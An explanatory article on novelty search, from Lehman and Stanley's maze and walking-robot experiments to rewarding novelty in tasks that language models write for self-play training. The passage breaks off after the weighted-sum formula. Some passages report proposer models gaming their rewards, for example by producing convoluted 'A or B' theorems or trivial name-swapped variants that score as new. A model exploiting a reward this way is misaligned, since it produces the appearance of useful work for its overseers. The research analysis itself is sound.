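# Novelty search and the rewarding of semantic novelty in tasks written by language models

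## Why language models that write tasks repeat themselves

Novelty search is a method from evolutionary computation, the branch of artificial intelligence that improves candidate solutions through repeated variation and selection. It favours candidates that behave unlike anything the search has produced before, whereas an ordinary search favours those that come closer to a goal. Researchers have since applied this principle to large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, and in particular to models that write tasks. A task may be a mathematics question, a programming puzzle, a conjecture to prove, or a simulated room with an instruction for a robot. Without some pressure to vary the tasks, models tend to write the same few repeatedly, with different names and numbers.

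### Why models write tasks

Much of the training of current language models uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This uses up many tasks, and people write them slowly. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) warned that building large sets of expert-written questions may soon become unsustainable. They also gave a more speculative reason to automate task writing: a system that had surpassed human ability might learn little from tasks that humans can devise.

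Developers now act on the practical half of that argument. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, calls tasks the "fundamental fuel for agent learning", where an agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek introduced no new algorithms for this stage of training and credited essentially all of the gains to the scale, diversity and checkability of its machine-made tasks and environments. The quantities have grown fast. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an earlier report, described an automatic agent that had built 1,827 task environments. The pipeline in *SCALECUA* (2026) writes roughly 35,000 candidate tasks a day for models that operate a desktop computer.

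Models write tests as well as training material. Simulated environments serve both purposes, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), and they have become cheap. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for command-line work, generation cost $113.66 and yielded 105 accepted tasks, or about $1.08 each, excluding evaluation.

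*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) belongs to a field called open-endedness, which aims to build an algorithm that invents and solves new challenges indefinitely, as biological evolution and human culture seem to do. A generator that starts to repeat itself fails at this aim, however good its individual tasks are.

### The proposer, the solver and the difficulty reward

Usually, a proposer (some papers call it the challenger, questioner or conjecturer) writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. The proposer and solver may be separate models or one model in two roles. In *Absolute Zero*, the verifier is a Python interpreter. For one type of task, the proposer writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program and records the output, and the solver has to predict that output from the program and input alone. For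 mathematical theorems, the verifier can be Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs line by line.

Write $x$ for the task, $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for the solver's $k$ attempts, and $v(x, y_j)$ for the verdict on attempt $j$, which is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The solve rate is the share of attempts that succeed:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v(x, y_j)$$

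The solver earns its reward by being right. The proposer needs a different one, because a proposer that earned reward whenever the solver succeeded would write trivial questions. In its simplest form, the one Zhao and colleagues used, the proposer's difficulty reward is

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - s(x) & \text{if } 0 < s(x) < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s(x) = 0 \text{ or } s(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

A task gets no reward if the solver always solves it, because the solver has nothing left to learn from it. It also gets none if the solver never solves it, because there is no successful attempt to learn from and the task may be impossible or broken. For any other task, the reward is one minus the solve rate. With eight attempts, one success gives a reward of 7/8, while seven successes give only 1/8. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward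 to tasks that the solver barely manages.

Other systems use differently shaped reward curves. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare several of the formulas in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. R-Zero, a widely copied 2025 system, uses $1 - 2\,|s - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ before deductions, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. R-Zero has no answer key, so its $s$ is the share of attempts that agree with the solver's most common answer.

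After each round, reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to write the kinds of task that earned more reward. Meanwhile, the solver trains on the new tasks and improves, which lowers the proposer's reward for tasks the solver has mastered and shifts the reward towards harder ones. In theory, the proposer therefore keeps supplying harder tasks as the solver improves.

### Trivial variants

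The difficulty reward depends only on a task's solve rate $s$, so a copy of an earlier task earns as much as a new task with the same solve rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the proposer a different reward because equally difficult tasks can exercise different skills and be more or less useful for training.

The standard illustration comes from Faldor and colleagues, who point out that countless describable tasks are "learnable but not meaningful", such as kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. Suppose a simulated robot scores in three of eight attempts from one spot, so the solve rate is 3/8 and the reward is 5/8. If the ball starts five centimetres further left, the robot will probably score about as often, for about the same reward. A proposer could fill a whole training run with such tasks. Each would count as a separate task of suitable difficulty, but together they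 would teach the robot little beyond one kick.

A trivial variant differs from an earlier task in wording, names or numbers but requires the same work. Such variants turn up wherever models write tasks. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels, which have unrelated nouns but nearly the same solution procedure. For office work, *Occamy-1.0* (2026) does not count surface-level variants of one workflow as added diversity.

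Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, treat two mathematics questions as the same type when they share essentially the same setup and ask for the same kind of thing. New numbers or wording do not make a new type, but two questions are not repeats merely because both belong to geometry. Close variations can also be useful. Faldor and colleagues defend some in their own collection, such as fetching an object outdoors, across connected rooms, or from another level by way of a ramp, arguing that the variety may make an agent more robust. Whether a change is trivial therefore depends on how it affects the work the task requires, and the solve rate contains almost no information about that.

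The falling reward for mastered tasks only weakly discourages repetition. As the solver masters goal kicks, its solve rate on them approaches 1 and the proposer's reward for them approaches 0, which favours other tasks. But in R-Zero the solver stays frozen while the proposer trains, so a hundred near-copies can each earn the full reward before the solver has learned anything from them. A small change that makes the task harder, such as a more distant goal, also restores the reward without adding a new kind of task. Switching to an unfamiliar kind of task is riskier, because it may well turn out to be impossible or too easy and earn nothing.

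Li, Huang and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from the training pool of R-Zero's fifth round and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, group them by mathematical task. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, even though R-Zero already penalizes questions with similar wording. The exact share depends on what GPT-5.6-Sol counted as the same task.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for difficulty alone more cleanly in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, training a proposer of Lean theorems for far longer than earlier experiments had. When they rewarded the proposer by solve rate alone, it settled on one kind of problem that earned reward. More than 80% of its theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B", and these long, convoluted statements did little to help the solver.

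### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To detect repetition among thousands of tasks, researchers need an automatic measure of how alike two texts are. The commonest one uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts of similar meaning tend to get similar lists. One can picture the list as an arrow from the origin of a graph. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

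$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with one task at $(4, 3)$ and another at $(3, 4)$. Both embeddings have length 5, so their similarity is $(12 + 12)/25 = 0.96$, and the tasks count as closely related. A third task at $(-3, 4)$ is at right angles to the task at $(4, 3)$, so their similarity is $(-12 + 12)/25 = 0$.

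Real embeddings are much longer. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) used lists of 1,536 numbers and treated any pair with a similarity above 0.85 as near-duplicates. In the paper's example, "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel" share no words but have almost the same embedding.

### Repetition without any training

Using this measure, Lingo and Chhajer showed that models repeat themselves even when no reward is involved. They asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for a batch of five exam questions in biology or computer science 200 times, clearing the conversation after each batch. The questions were varied in the first 30 batches, but 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The rate depends a good deal on the subject, and it was only about 4% for ideas about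 sustainable packaging.

In their explanation, the model has no record of what it wrote in earlier requests, so it returns to whatever is most probable. A training loop adds to this tendency. Yu, Liang and colleagues call the result diversity collapse, and argue that the model's questions drift towards familiar material because its underlying knowledge stays fixed during self-play.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write 1,000 queries each without examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which uses the similarities between items to estimate how many effectively distinct kinds a collection contains. A thousand copies of one query would score 1. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. A pool of 175 seed tasks from an older project, Self-Instruct, scored 20.0.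 Prompting the generator with that whole pool raised the score for its 1,000 queries to 29.1, so models can write more varied queries than the scores without examples suggest.

The same repetition appears on a larger scale in poetry. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and found that they rely heavily on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs. The models can also produce varied and unusual work, but they rarely do. A reward might make such work more common, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that a model sometimes produces.

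### Rewarding a task for being unlike earlier ones

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to repeat itself. Zhao and colleagues show their proposer a few of its past tasks and instruct it to write something different, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it does. Another common remedy is to filter out duplicates. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* trains its task-writing model on difficulty and correctness and removes duplicates in a separate step. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *OS-Helix* that a model working mainly from its own prior knowledge writes "generic, repetitive instruction patterns" for desktop software, and they also discard near-duplicates at the end. Filters keep copies out of the training set but don't change the proposer, so if it writes more and more copies, a growing share of the budget goes to tasks that the filter discards.

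The alternative is to make difference from earlier tasks part of the proposer's reward, so that a copy receives a lower reward than an original task of the same difficulty. This applies the principle of novelty search to tasks. The designer must choose which description of a task to compare, which earlier tasks to compare it with, and how to measure the difference.

Whether a task counts as new depends on how it is described. Moving the ball creates a new kicking task for a robot if tasks are described by the ball's coordinates, but not if they are described by the skills the robot needs. For mathematics questions, Li, He and colleagues compare short programs that solve the questions, with the nouns replaced by variables, so a question about chickens looks much like the same question about cars.

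The set of earlier tasks that new ones are compared with matters just as much. Comparing tasks only within the current batch takes little compute, but it lets the proposer repeat tasks from earlier rounds without penalty. Li, He and colleagues observed this in R-Zero, where the penalty for repetition within a batch fell during training while similarity to questions from earlier rounds rose. Comparing new tasks with an archive of everything written so far penalises these repeats too, but requires more comparisons.

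The similarity of two tasks can be measured by counting shared words, computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, or asking another language model. The pipeline in *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) uses a model to reject candidates that have the same core action and the same files as an accepted task. Once a measure is part of the reward, training also pushes the proposer towards tasks that score as different, and changing names is usually the easiest change to try.

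## The novelty search algorithm and its first experiments

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, introduced novelty search, an algorithm that rewards difference, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) described it at length. Lehman and Stanley tested the algorithm on simulated robots and proposed it as a remedy for a common failure of evolutionary search.

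### Evolutionary search and deception

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, for example 250 small neural networks that can each steer a robot. It tests each network and gives it a score, called its fitness. The algorithm then copies the networks with the highest fitness, making small random changes (mutations) and sometimes mixing two parents, and replaces weaker networks with the offspring. Fitness usually measures progress towards a goal. For a robot in a maze, an obvious measure is how close it stops to the exit.

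This measure fails in a maze with a dead end that runs almost up to the exit. A robot that drives into the dead end stops close to the exit and scores well, so its offspring fill the population. A robot that sets out on the correct route, which at first leads away from the exit, scores worse and leaves few offspring or none. Researchers call it deception when a goal-based score leads the search into a dead end like this. Lehman and Stanley apply the word to any problem in which a reasonable algorithm that follows its fitness score fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer gets free by pushing the fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

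The book chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) argues that stepping stones, the intermediate results that lead to a goal, often look nothing like the goal. Its example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by picking the ones they like from sets of random variations. Visitors have bred recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors of most of these pictures looked like something else, and people had kept them for other reasons. Visitors who set out to breed a particular object often failed. When researchers gave the same algorithm a finished Picbreeder picture as its target, it could not effectively reproduce it. These results support the idea of stepping stones, but they don't test any automatic way of finding them, because people did the selecting on Picbreeder.

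Lehman and Stanley propose rewarding every candidate that does something new, which a search can do even if nobody can tell in advance which stepping stones lead to the goal. They remove the goal from the score and leave the rest of the evolutionary algorithm unchanged.

### How the algorithm works

The designer first chooses a behaviour characterisation, the description of each candidate that the algorithm will compare. For the maze, this was the robot's final position. Two robots stuck in the same corner therefore count as alike, even if their networks and routes differ. A robot that never leaves the start counts as very different from one that reaches the exit, but the algorithm gives no extra reward for reaching the exit.

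After testing a candidate $x$, the algorithm looks for the $k$ behaviours closest to it, both in the current population and in the archive, a permanent record of earlier behaviours. The candidate's novelty score is its sparseness, the average distance to these $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, and $\operatorname{dist}$ is a distance between behaviours, chosen by the designer. (Lehman and Stanley's own papers start the sum at $i = 0$, a misprint that later papers correct.) A high score means that few candidates have behaved similarly. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still measures novelty by how sparse a solution's neighbourhood is.

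A candidate enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold, $\rho_{\min}$. In the 2008 experiments, the threshold started at 3.0. It fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% whenever more than four candidates entered within that number of evaluations. Each candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.

The most novel candidates then reproduce, as the fittest do in an ordinary search. The program still checks each candidate against the goal, but only to determine when to stop.

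### A small example

This example uses $k = 2$ and straight-line distance, and it ignores the population so that only the archive matters. The archive holds four final positions, with $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ near the start and $(6,6)$ in a distant corner.

A robot that stops at $(1,1)$ is 1 unit from each of its two nearest entries, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so its score is $(1 + 1)/2 = 1.0$. For a robot that stops at $(6,2)$, the nearest entries are $(6,6)$, 4 units away, and $(1,0)$, $\sqrt{29} \approx 5.39$ units away, so its score is about 4.7. With a threshold of 3.0, only the robot at $(6,2)$ enters the archive.

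Suppose another robot stops at $(6,3)$. Before $(6,2)$ entered the archive, its nearest neighbours would have been $(6,6)$ and $(1,0)$, at distances of 3 and about 5.83, for a score of about 4.4. Afterwards, its nearest neighbours are $(6,2)$ and $(6,6)$, at distances of 1 and 3, for a score of 2.0. The second robot to reach this part of the maze therefore scores less than half of what it would have scored as the first, whereas the difficulty reward is not reduced for a repeat.

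A repeat still has some value even with the archive. An exact copy of $(6,2)$ would score $(0 + 4)/2 = 2.0$, because the average includes a second neighbour. Lehman and Stanley used $k = 15$, so one archived copy sets only one of fifteen distances to zero, and the score in a region approaches zero only after many candidates have ended there. Squaring the distances, as *Abandoning Objectives* does for the maze, would leave the score of $(1,1)$ at 1.0 but raise that of $(6,2)$ from 4.7 to 22.5.

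### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley designed two mazes with dead ends leading towards the exit. In the medium maze, a robot could avoid the dead ends by weaving through a harder passage. In the hard maze, the successful route first led through areas of much lower fitness. The robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four that gave the rough direction of the exit. It had 400 time steps to drive and succeeded if it finished within five units of the exit.

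The experiments compared three ways of scoring the neural networks that controlled the robots. Fitness was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the exit, novelty was the sparseness of its final position, and the third method assigned random scores. All three used the same settings of NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The robots could sense the direction of the exit under every method, so only the selection of parents differed. Each method was run 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

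| Score used for selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations needed | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations on average in its successful runs. Random selection also ignored the misleading score but did poorly, so dropping that score cannot by itself explain why novelty search succeeded.

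The book chapter compares the methods on 360 randomly generated mazes, with ten runs per method on each, because two mazes drawn to be deceptive cannot show how often novelty search has the advantage. The robots ran short evolved programs instead of neural networks. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search solved significantly more of these mazes than fitness or random selection did. But all three methods did worse as the shortest route to the exit grew longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes where that route exceeded 80 steps. Novelty search postpones failure as problems get harder, but these results give no reason to think it prevents failure.

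*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) repeated the original comparison. On the medium maze, fitness-based search took about twice as long as novelty search, compared with three times as long in Lehman and Stanley's experiment. On a harder maze, fitness-based search never found the exit, and novelty search found it in only some runs. Novelty search again did better, but the size of its advantage depends on the maze and the implementation.

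Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest passing its best candidates to an ordinary fitness-based search, or rewarding novelty and fitness together. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, tested the second option on six mazes, with 30 runs per method on each. Weighting novelty and fitness equally solved the mazes in significantly more runs than novelty alone, but raising novelty's share to 75% removed most of the benefit. They caution that the best weighting may depend on the task, but the result suggests that the early experiments do not justify always ignoring the goal.

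### How much of the past to store

The archive grows throughout a run, so each novelty score takes more and more comparisons to compute. To test whether the search needed the full archive, Lehman and Stanley repeated the hard-maze experiment with a limit of 250 entries. Once the archive was full, each new entry replaced the oldest. Novelty search solved the maze in all 40 runs, and its average of 38,324 evaluations was not significantly different from the result with an unlimited archive. They suggest that losing old behaviours did little harm because the current population may no longer have been able to return to them.

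Gomes and colleagues varied the archive and the number of neighbours more systematically. The archive's growth rate had no significant effect on success, but archives of randomly chosen candidates led to more even exploration than archives of the most novel ones, and generally to more solved mazes. One proposed explanation is that storing every highly novel candidate immediately lowers the score of a region that the search has only begun to explore. With either kind of archive, the usual $k = 15$ neighbours was the best value or statistically indistinguishable from it.

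They also ran the search without an archive. With $k = 5$, it solved about as many mazes as the versions with archives, so the current population alone can sometimes provide enough contrast. But when they averaged each candidate's distance to the entire population, again without an archive, the results were significantly worse than in every other variant. A candidate can have a high average distance even when the population contains several close copies of it.

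### A walking robot

A maze is an unusually convenient test because a final position is easy to record and closely related to the goal. The second experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* was harder. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and its network had only two inputs, which registered whether each foot was touching the ground. Almost all random networks make such a robot fall over. A fitness score based on distance can then favour robots that lunge forward and fall the furthest, which is a poor start for learning to walk. A network that swings the legs usefully but falls sooner gets a low score.

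For novelty search, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by the position of its centre of mass at every second of the trial. At first, a new way of falling earned a high score. Once the archive contained many kinds of fall, a robot could score highly by staying upright for longer, and eventually by walking.

Over 50 runs of each method, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from fitness-based search. The best single walker covered 13.7 metres under novelty search and 6.8 metres under fitness-based search. Novelty search's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04. It found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs, while more than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

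The novelty score used the robot's position throughout the trial, while the fitness score used only the start and end. Lehman and Stanley argue that a fitness function could not use the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking. Their argument is reasonable, but the difference in information means that the experiment compares two complete designs and isolates the effect of novelty less cleanly than the maze experiment does.

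### Why this is not exhaustive search

A search without a goal might seem to amount to trying everything. Lehman and Stanley anticipated the objection and gave two main replies.

First, a vast number of networks collapse into a much smaller number of behaviours. NEAT can generate endless networks by adding connections, but a robot in an enclosed maze can only stop somewhere inside it, and all networks that stop at the same point count as the same behaviour. Once the archive covers that point well, further networks that end there score low on novelty and seldom reproduce, whereas an exhaustive search would keep testing them. The walls of the maze, or the laws of physics for the walking robot, keep the number of distinct behaviours manageable.

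Their second reply is that novelty search tends to find simple behaviours before complex ones, so it may reach a solution long before it has tried most of the complicated alternatives. NEAT starts with small networks, which can produce only fairly simple behaviour, such as driving straight into a wall. Once the search has used up the different ways of hitting a wall, a robot has to avoid the wall to earn a high novelty score, and this may require a larger network. As evidence, they cite the size of the networks that solved the medium maze, which averaged 24.6 connections under novelty search and 66.7 under fitness-based search.

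The first reply has held up better. Gomes and colleagues also ran novelty search with a plain genetic algorithm, in which every network had the same fixed structure. With well-chosen mutation rates, this version solved the mazes and explored them evenly about as well as the version with NEAT. Growth from small networks to large ones is therefore not essential to success in mazes, although it may still explain why the solutions were so compact. With either algorithm, many different networks produce the same behaviour.

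### Uniform sampling of behaviours

In *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) assert that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours. Over a long enough run, its candidates would be spread over the reachable behaviours as evenly as if each behaviour had the same chance of being chosen.

The sparseness formula gives low scores to candidates in crowded regions and high scores to those in sparse regions, so selection keeps moving the population towards the gaps. As the gaps fill, scores there fall too, and the differences in density shrink.

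Sampling behaviours uniformly at random is harder than it sounds, because a designer has no direct way to do it. A program can pick networks at random, but nobody knows which network will produce a given behaviour. Nearly all random networks make the walking robot fall over, so sampling them would yield thousands of falls and hardly any steps. If Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx are right, novelty search gradually corrects this imbalance, which they consider an attractive property.

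They argue from a model that they checked against one classic experiment. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024), a theoretical paper, still describes their claim as a hypothesis. Measurements also suggest that ordinary runs stop well short of the limit. Gomes and colleagues divided each maze into 100 equal regions and measured how evenly the final positions were spread among them, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The average was well below 1 for every combination of archive and $k$.

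The archive can determine whether a search gets near the limit at all. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) describes a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie on a spiral. Straight-line distance is a poor measure here because points on neighbouring turns can be close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral. It gives lower novelty scores to the inner turns, and mutations also tended to push candidates outwards. Without an archive, the search got stuck near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, the population moved outwards until it had filled the outer turns, came back towards the centre, and repeated this in smaller and smaller swings until it had covered the whole spiral.

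On the spiral, the archive helped by sending the search back to places it had already visited, which complicates the usual explanation that an archive prevents such returns. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries failed, and the search needed more than 1,000 to succeed consistently. Lehman and Stanley's success with 250 entries does not contradict this, because their robots had to reach only one place in the maze, whereas Salehi and colleagues wanted the search to cover every place. A generator meant to produce the full range of possible tasks has the second, more demanding aim.

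Novelty search also changes the candidates themselves, which a description of it as uniform sampling leaves out. An evenly spread population is therefore not just a random collection of networks. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) produced thousands of mutated offspring from individual candidates and recorded where they ended up, both in the hard maze and in a task where a robotic arm pushes a ball. Under novelty search, the offspring of a single parent came to cover a large share of the possible outcomes, and continued to do so long after the search had reached the limits of the space. They attribute this to the least populated region constantly changing, which gives a lasting advantage to parents whose offspring land in many different places.

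The dispute over whether novelty search has a goal is partly about words. Lehman and Stanley say that an objective is a region the search should move towards, whereas novelty depends only on what the search has already found. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, replies that the archive as a whole has a clear aim, which is to cover the space while keeping its entries well apart. In his simplified version of the algorithm, the archive stopped expanding even though the space was unbounded, and new entries only filled in the area it already spanned. The evidence is limited because he measures spacing by the largest distance between two entries, although his own definition concerns the closest pair. Still, his experiment gives a reason to doubt that a search for novelty will keep expanding just because it has room.

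The uniform-sampling argument also gives a rough estimate of how many attempts a search needs. If useful behaviours make up one thousandth of all reachable behaviours, a uniform sampler needs about 1,000 attempts on average to hit one. If the space contains ten times as many useless behaviours, it needs about 10,000. This estimate is too high for some cases, since Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search still solved the hard maze with far more detailed descriptions of behaviour. But it fits their finding that novelty search nearly always failed when they removed two of the maze's outer walls and let the robots wander off into empty space.

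## When novelty rewards differences that do not matter

Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze, so that a robot could drive out into empty space. Novelty search had solved the closed maze in 39 of 40 runs, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100. Fitness-based search solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, which is not significantly different.

In the closed maze, a robot could stop somewhere new only by getting past more walls, so a higher novelty score usually required better steering. In the open maze, a robot could also stop somewhere new by driving out and turning slightly further left than the last one, without getting better at navigating the maze. The space outside never fills up, so leaving remains just as rewarding as the archive grows.

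Lehman and Stanley noticed a milder form of the problem in closed mazes. After a robot reaches the exit, the search can go on indefinitely, producing robots that stop at slightly different points. Each has in a sense mastered a new function, but a human observer would be unimpressed. Lehman and Stanley also expected novelty search to struggle with pattern classification (sorting inputs into categories), because nothing comparable to walls or physics limits the answers a program can give.

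Written tasks can also vary without limit. A word problem that uses two names from a list of 100 and three whole numbers from 1 to 100 has about 9.9 billion versions, all requiring the same calculation. Many of these versions are close together, so they would eventually receive low novelty scores under a distance-based measure. But a writer can also move the calculation from a farm to a shipyard or a space station, and add any number of irrelevant details. If the description of a task includes its setting, every new setting adds novelty, and a new setting is much easier to invent than a new kind of problem.

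### What a description should leave out

Lehman and Stanley found in the closed hard maze that the length of a behaviour characterisation mattered less than which differences it ignored. They were testing whether a good characterisation should be as short as possible, as the failure in the open maze might suggest.

Lehman and Stanley first made the description longer by recording the robot's position at up to 200 evenly spaced moments, which gave up to 400 numbers. Two robots that reached the same point by different routes now counted as different, so the number of possible behaviours grew enormously. Even so, novelty search solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. They attribute this to NEAT's tendency to find simple behaviours first. The numbers were also closely related, since a robot's position at one moment limits where it can be at the next.

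Then they made the description coarser by laying a square grid over the maze and recording only the centre of the square where the robot stopped. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with two squares on each side, and ran the search 40 times with each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The four-by-four grid, which distinguished just 16 behaviours, was the slowest, averaging 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as with exact positions. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations.

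Finally, they described each robot only by its fitness, which depends on its distance from the exit. Novelty search then solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, which was better than selecting for fitness directly but much worse than using even the coarsest grids. Fitness did worse than the grids because it groups robots differently, not because it is less detailed, since a distance can take far more than 16 values. A grid square groups robots that stop near each other, while a distance groups all robots on a circle around the exit. A robot in a dead end can be as far from the exit as one on the correct route, so once the archive contains many robots from the dead end, the one on the correct route no longer looks new.

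Lehman and Stanley conclude that treating different behaviours as the same helps when their differences are irrelevant to the goal, but does harm when it hides a stepping stone to the goal. A task generator should therefore treat a puzzle about chickens and the same puzzle about cars as one task. It should not describe tasks by solve rate alone, because a geometry question and a logic puzzle would then count as the same task if the solver got each right half the time.

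Even two irrelevant features can make novelty search find worse solutions, as Gomes, Urbano and Christensen found in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*. They simulated five robots that had to share a charging station with room for one. One description of the robots' behaviour recorded the number that survived and their average energy. A longer description also included their average speed and average distance from the station. Over 30 runs with each description, novelty search using the shorter one consistently found ways to keep four or five robots alive. Its best solutions with the longer one were significantly worse.

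Speed and distance are easy to vary even when the whole group runs out of power, and the search mostly produced variations of this kind. In almost every region that it explored with the longer description, at most one robot survived. This may explain why two extra features did more harm than hundreds of extra positions had done in the maze, where a robot could not easily vary its route without steering. In another experiment, where robots had to gather in one place, Gomes and colleagues combined two closely related descriptions and saw no harm.

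The shorter description also had a drawback. It did not record speed, and one of the most interesting strategies appeared less often with it. In this strategy, a robot charged, moved a short distance away and stood almost still until its battery ran low. Novelty search therefore requires a designer to judge which differences matter, but not to know the order in which the stepping stones come.

### A minimal criterion

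In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which counts a candidate's novelty only if the candidate meets a condition set by the designer. They took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce to continue their lineages. Candidates that meet the condition compete on novelty as usual, and the rest cannot reproduce. In the open maze, for example, the condition might be that the robot stays inside.

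Lehman and Stanley tried the method on two maze tasks, where it found solutions more consistently than either ordinary novelty search or fitness-based search. However, Gomes and colleagues point out that selection becomes random if no early candidate meets the criterion, because all failing candidates rank equally. The designer may then have to start the search with a candidate evolved specifically to pass. A strict criterion also wastes evaluations, since many mutated offspring fail it, and it can rule out useful intermediate steps. In the charging task, only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials, so requiring all five to survive would probably have left the search with nothing to select.

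Gomes and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a criterion that starts at zero and rises. In each generation $g$, the program finds the median fitness $v_g$ and raises the threshold $m$ part of the way towards it:

$$m_g = m_{g-1} + S \cdot \max(0,\; v_g - m_{g-1})$$

They set $S$ to 0.25, so if the threshold is 0.20 and the median is 0.40, the new threshold is 0.25. The threshold never falls, and candidates below it score zero. This method reached significantly higher fitness than novelty alone with the longer description of the charging task, but the two methods did about equally well with the shorter one.

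The rising threshold did much worse in mazes. Gomes and colleagues tested it in six and found it generally ineffective. In the most deceptive mazes, it did worse than novelty alone. They attribute this to deception. When the correct route first leads away from the exit, a threshold based on closeness to the exit eliminates the robots that take it. A minimal criterion is therefore safer when it checks whether a candidate is usable at all than when it measures progress towards the goal.

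The natural criterion for a task generator is that the solver sometimes solves the task and that the task is valid, meaning that its statement makes sense and its answer key is right. Without this criterion, a reward for novelty would encourage nonsense, because an incoherent question can easily differ from every earlier one.

In *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes new mathematics problems by modifying old ones, and a smaller model attempts each new problem 16 times. The system keeps problems with a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.9, which means 2 to 14 successes. The smaller model failed all 16 attempts on the vast majority of the problems. Each version of the method generated 320,000 problems, of which about 80,000 on average passed. The search still had problems to modify because it started from 7,500 existing ones.

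A criterion that removes tasks that are useless for training usually keeps trivial variants of the tasks it accepts. The generator still needs a way of describing tasks that treats a variant and its original as alike.

### A weighted sum of novelty and fitness

Another remedy is to reward candidates for novelty and fitness together. The two scores usually have different scales, so the program first rescales each one to run from 0 for the lowest value in the population to 1 for the highest. It then computes

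$$\text{score}(x) = (1 - w)\,\text{fitness}(x) + w\,\text{novelty}(x),$$

where the designer chooses the weight $w$.

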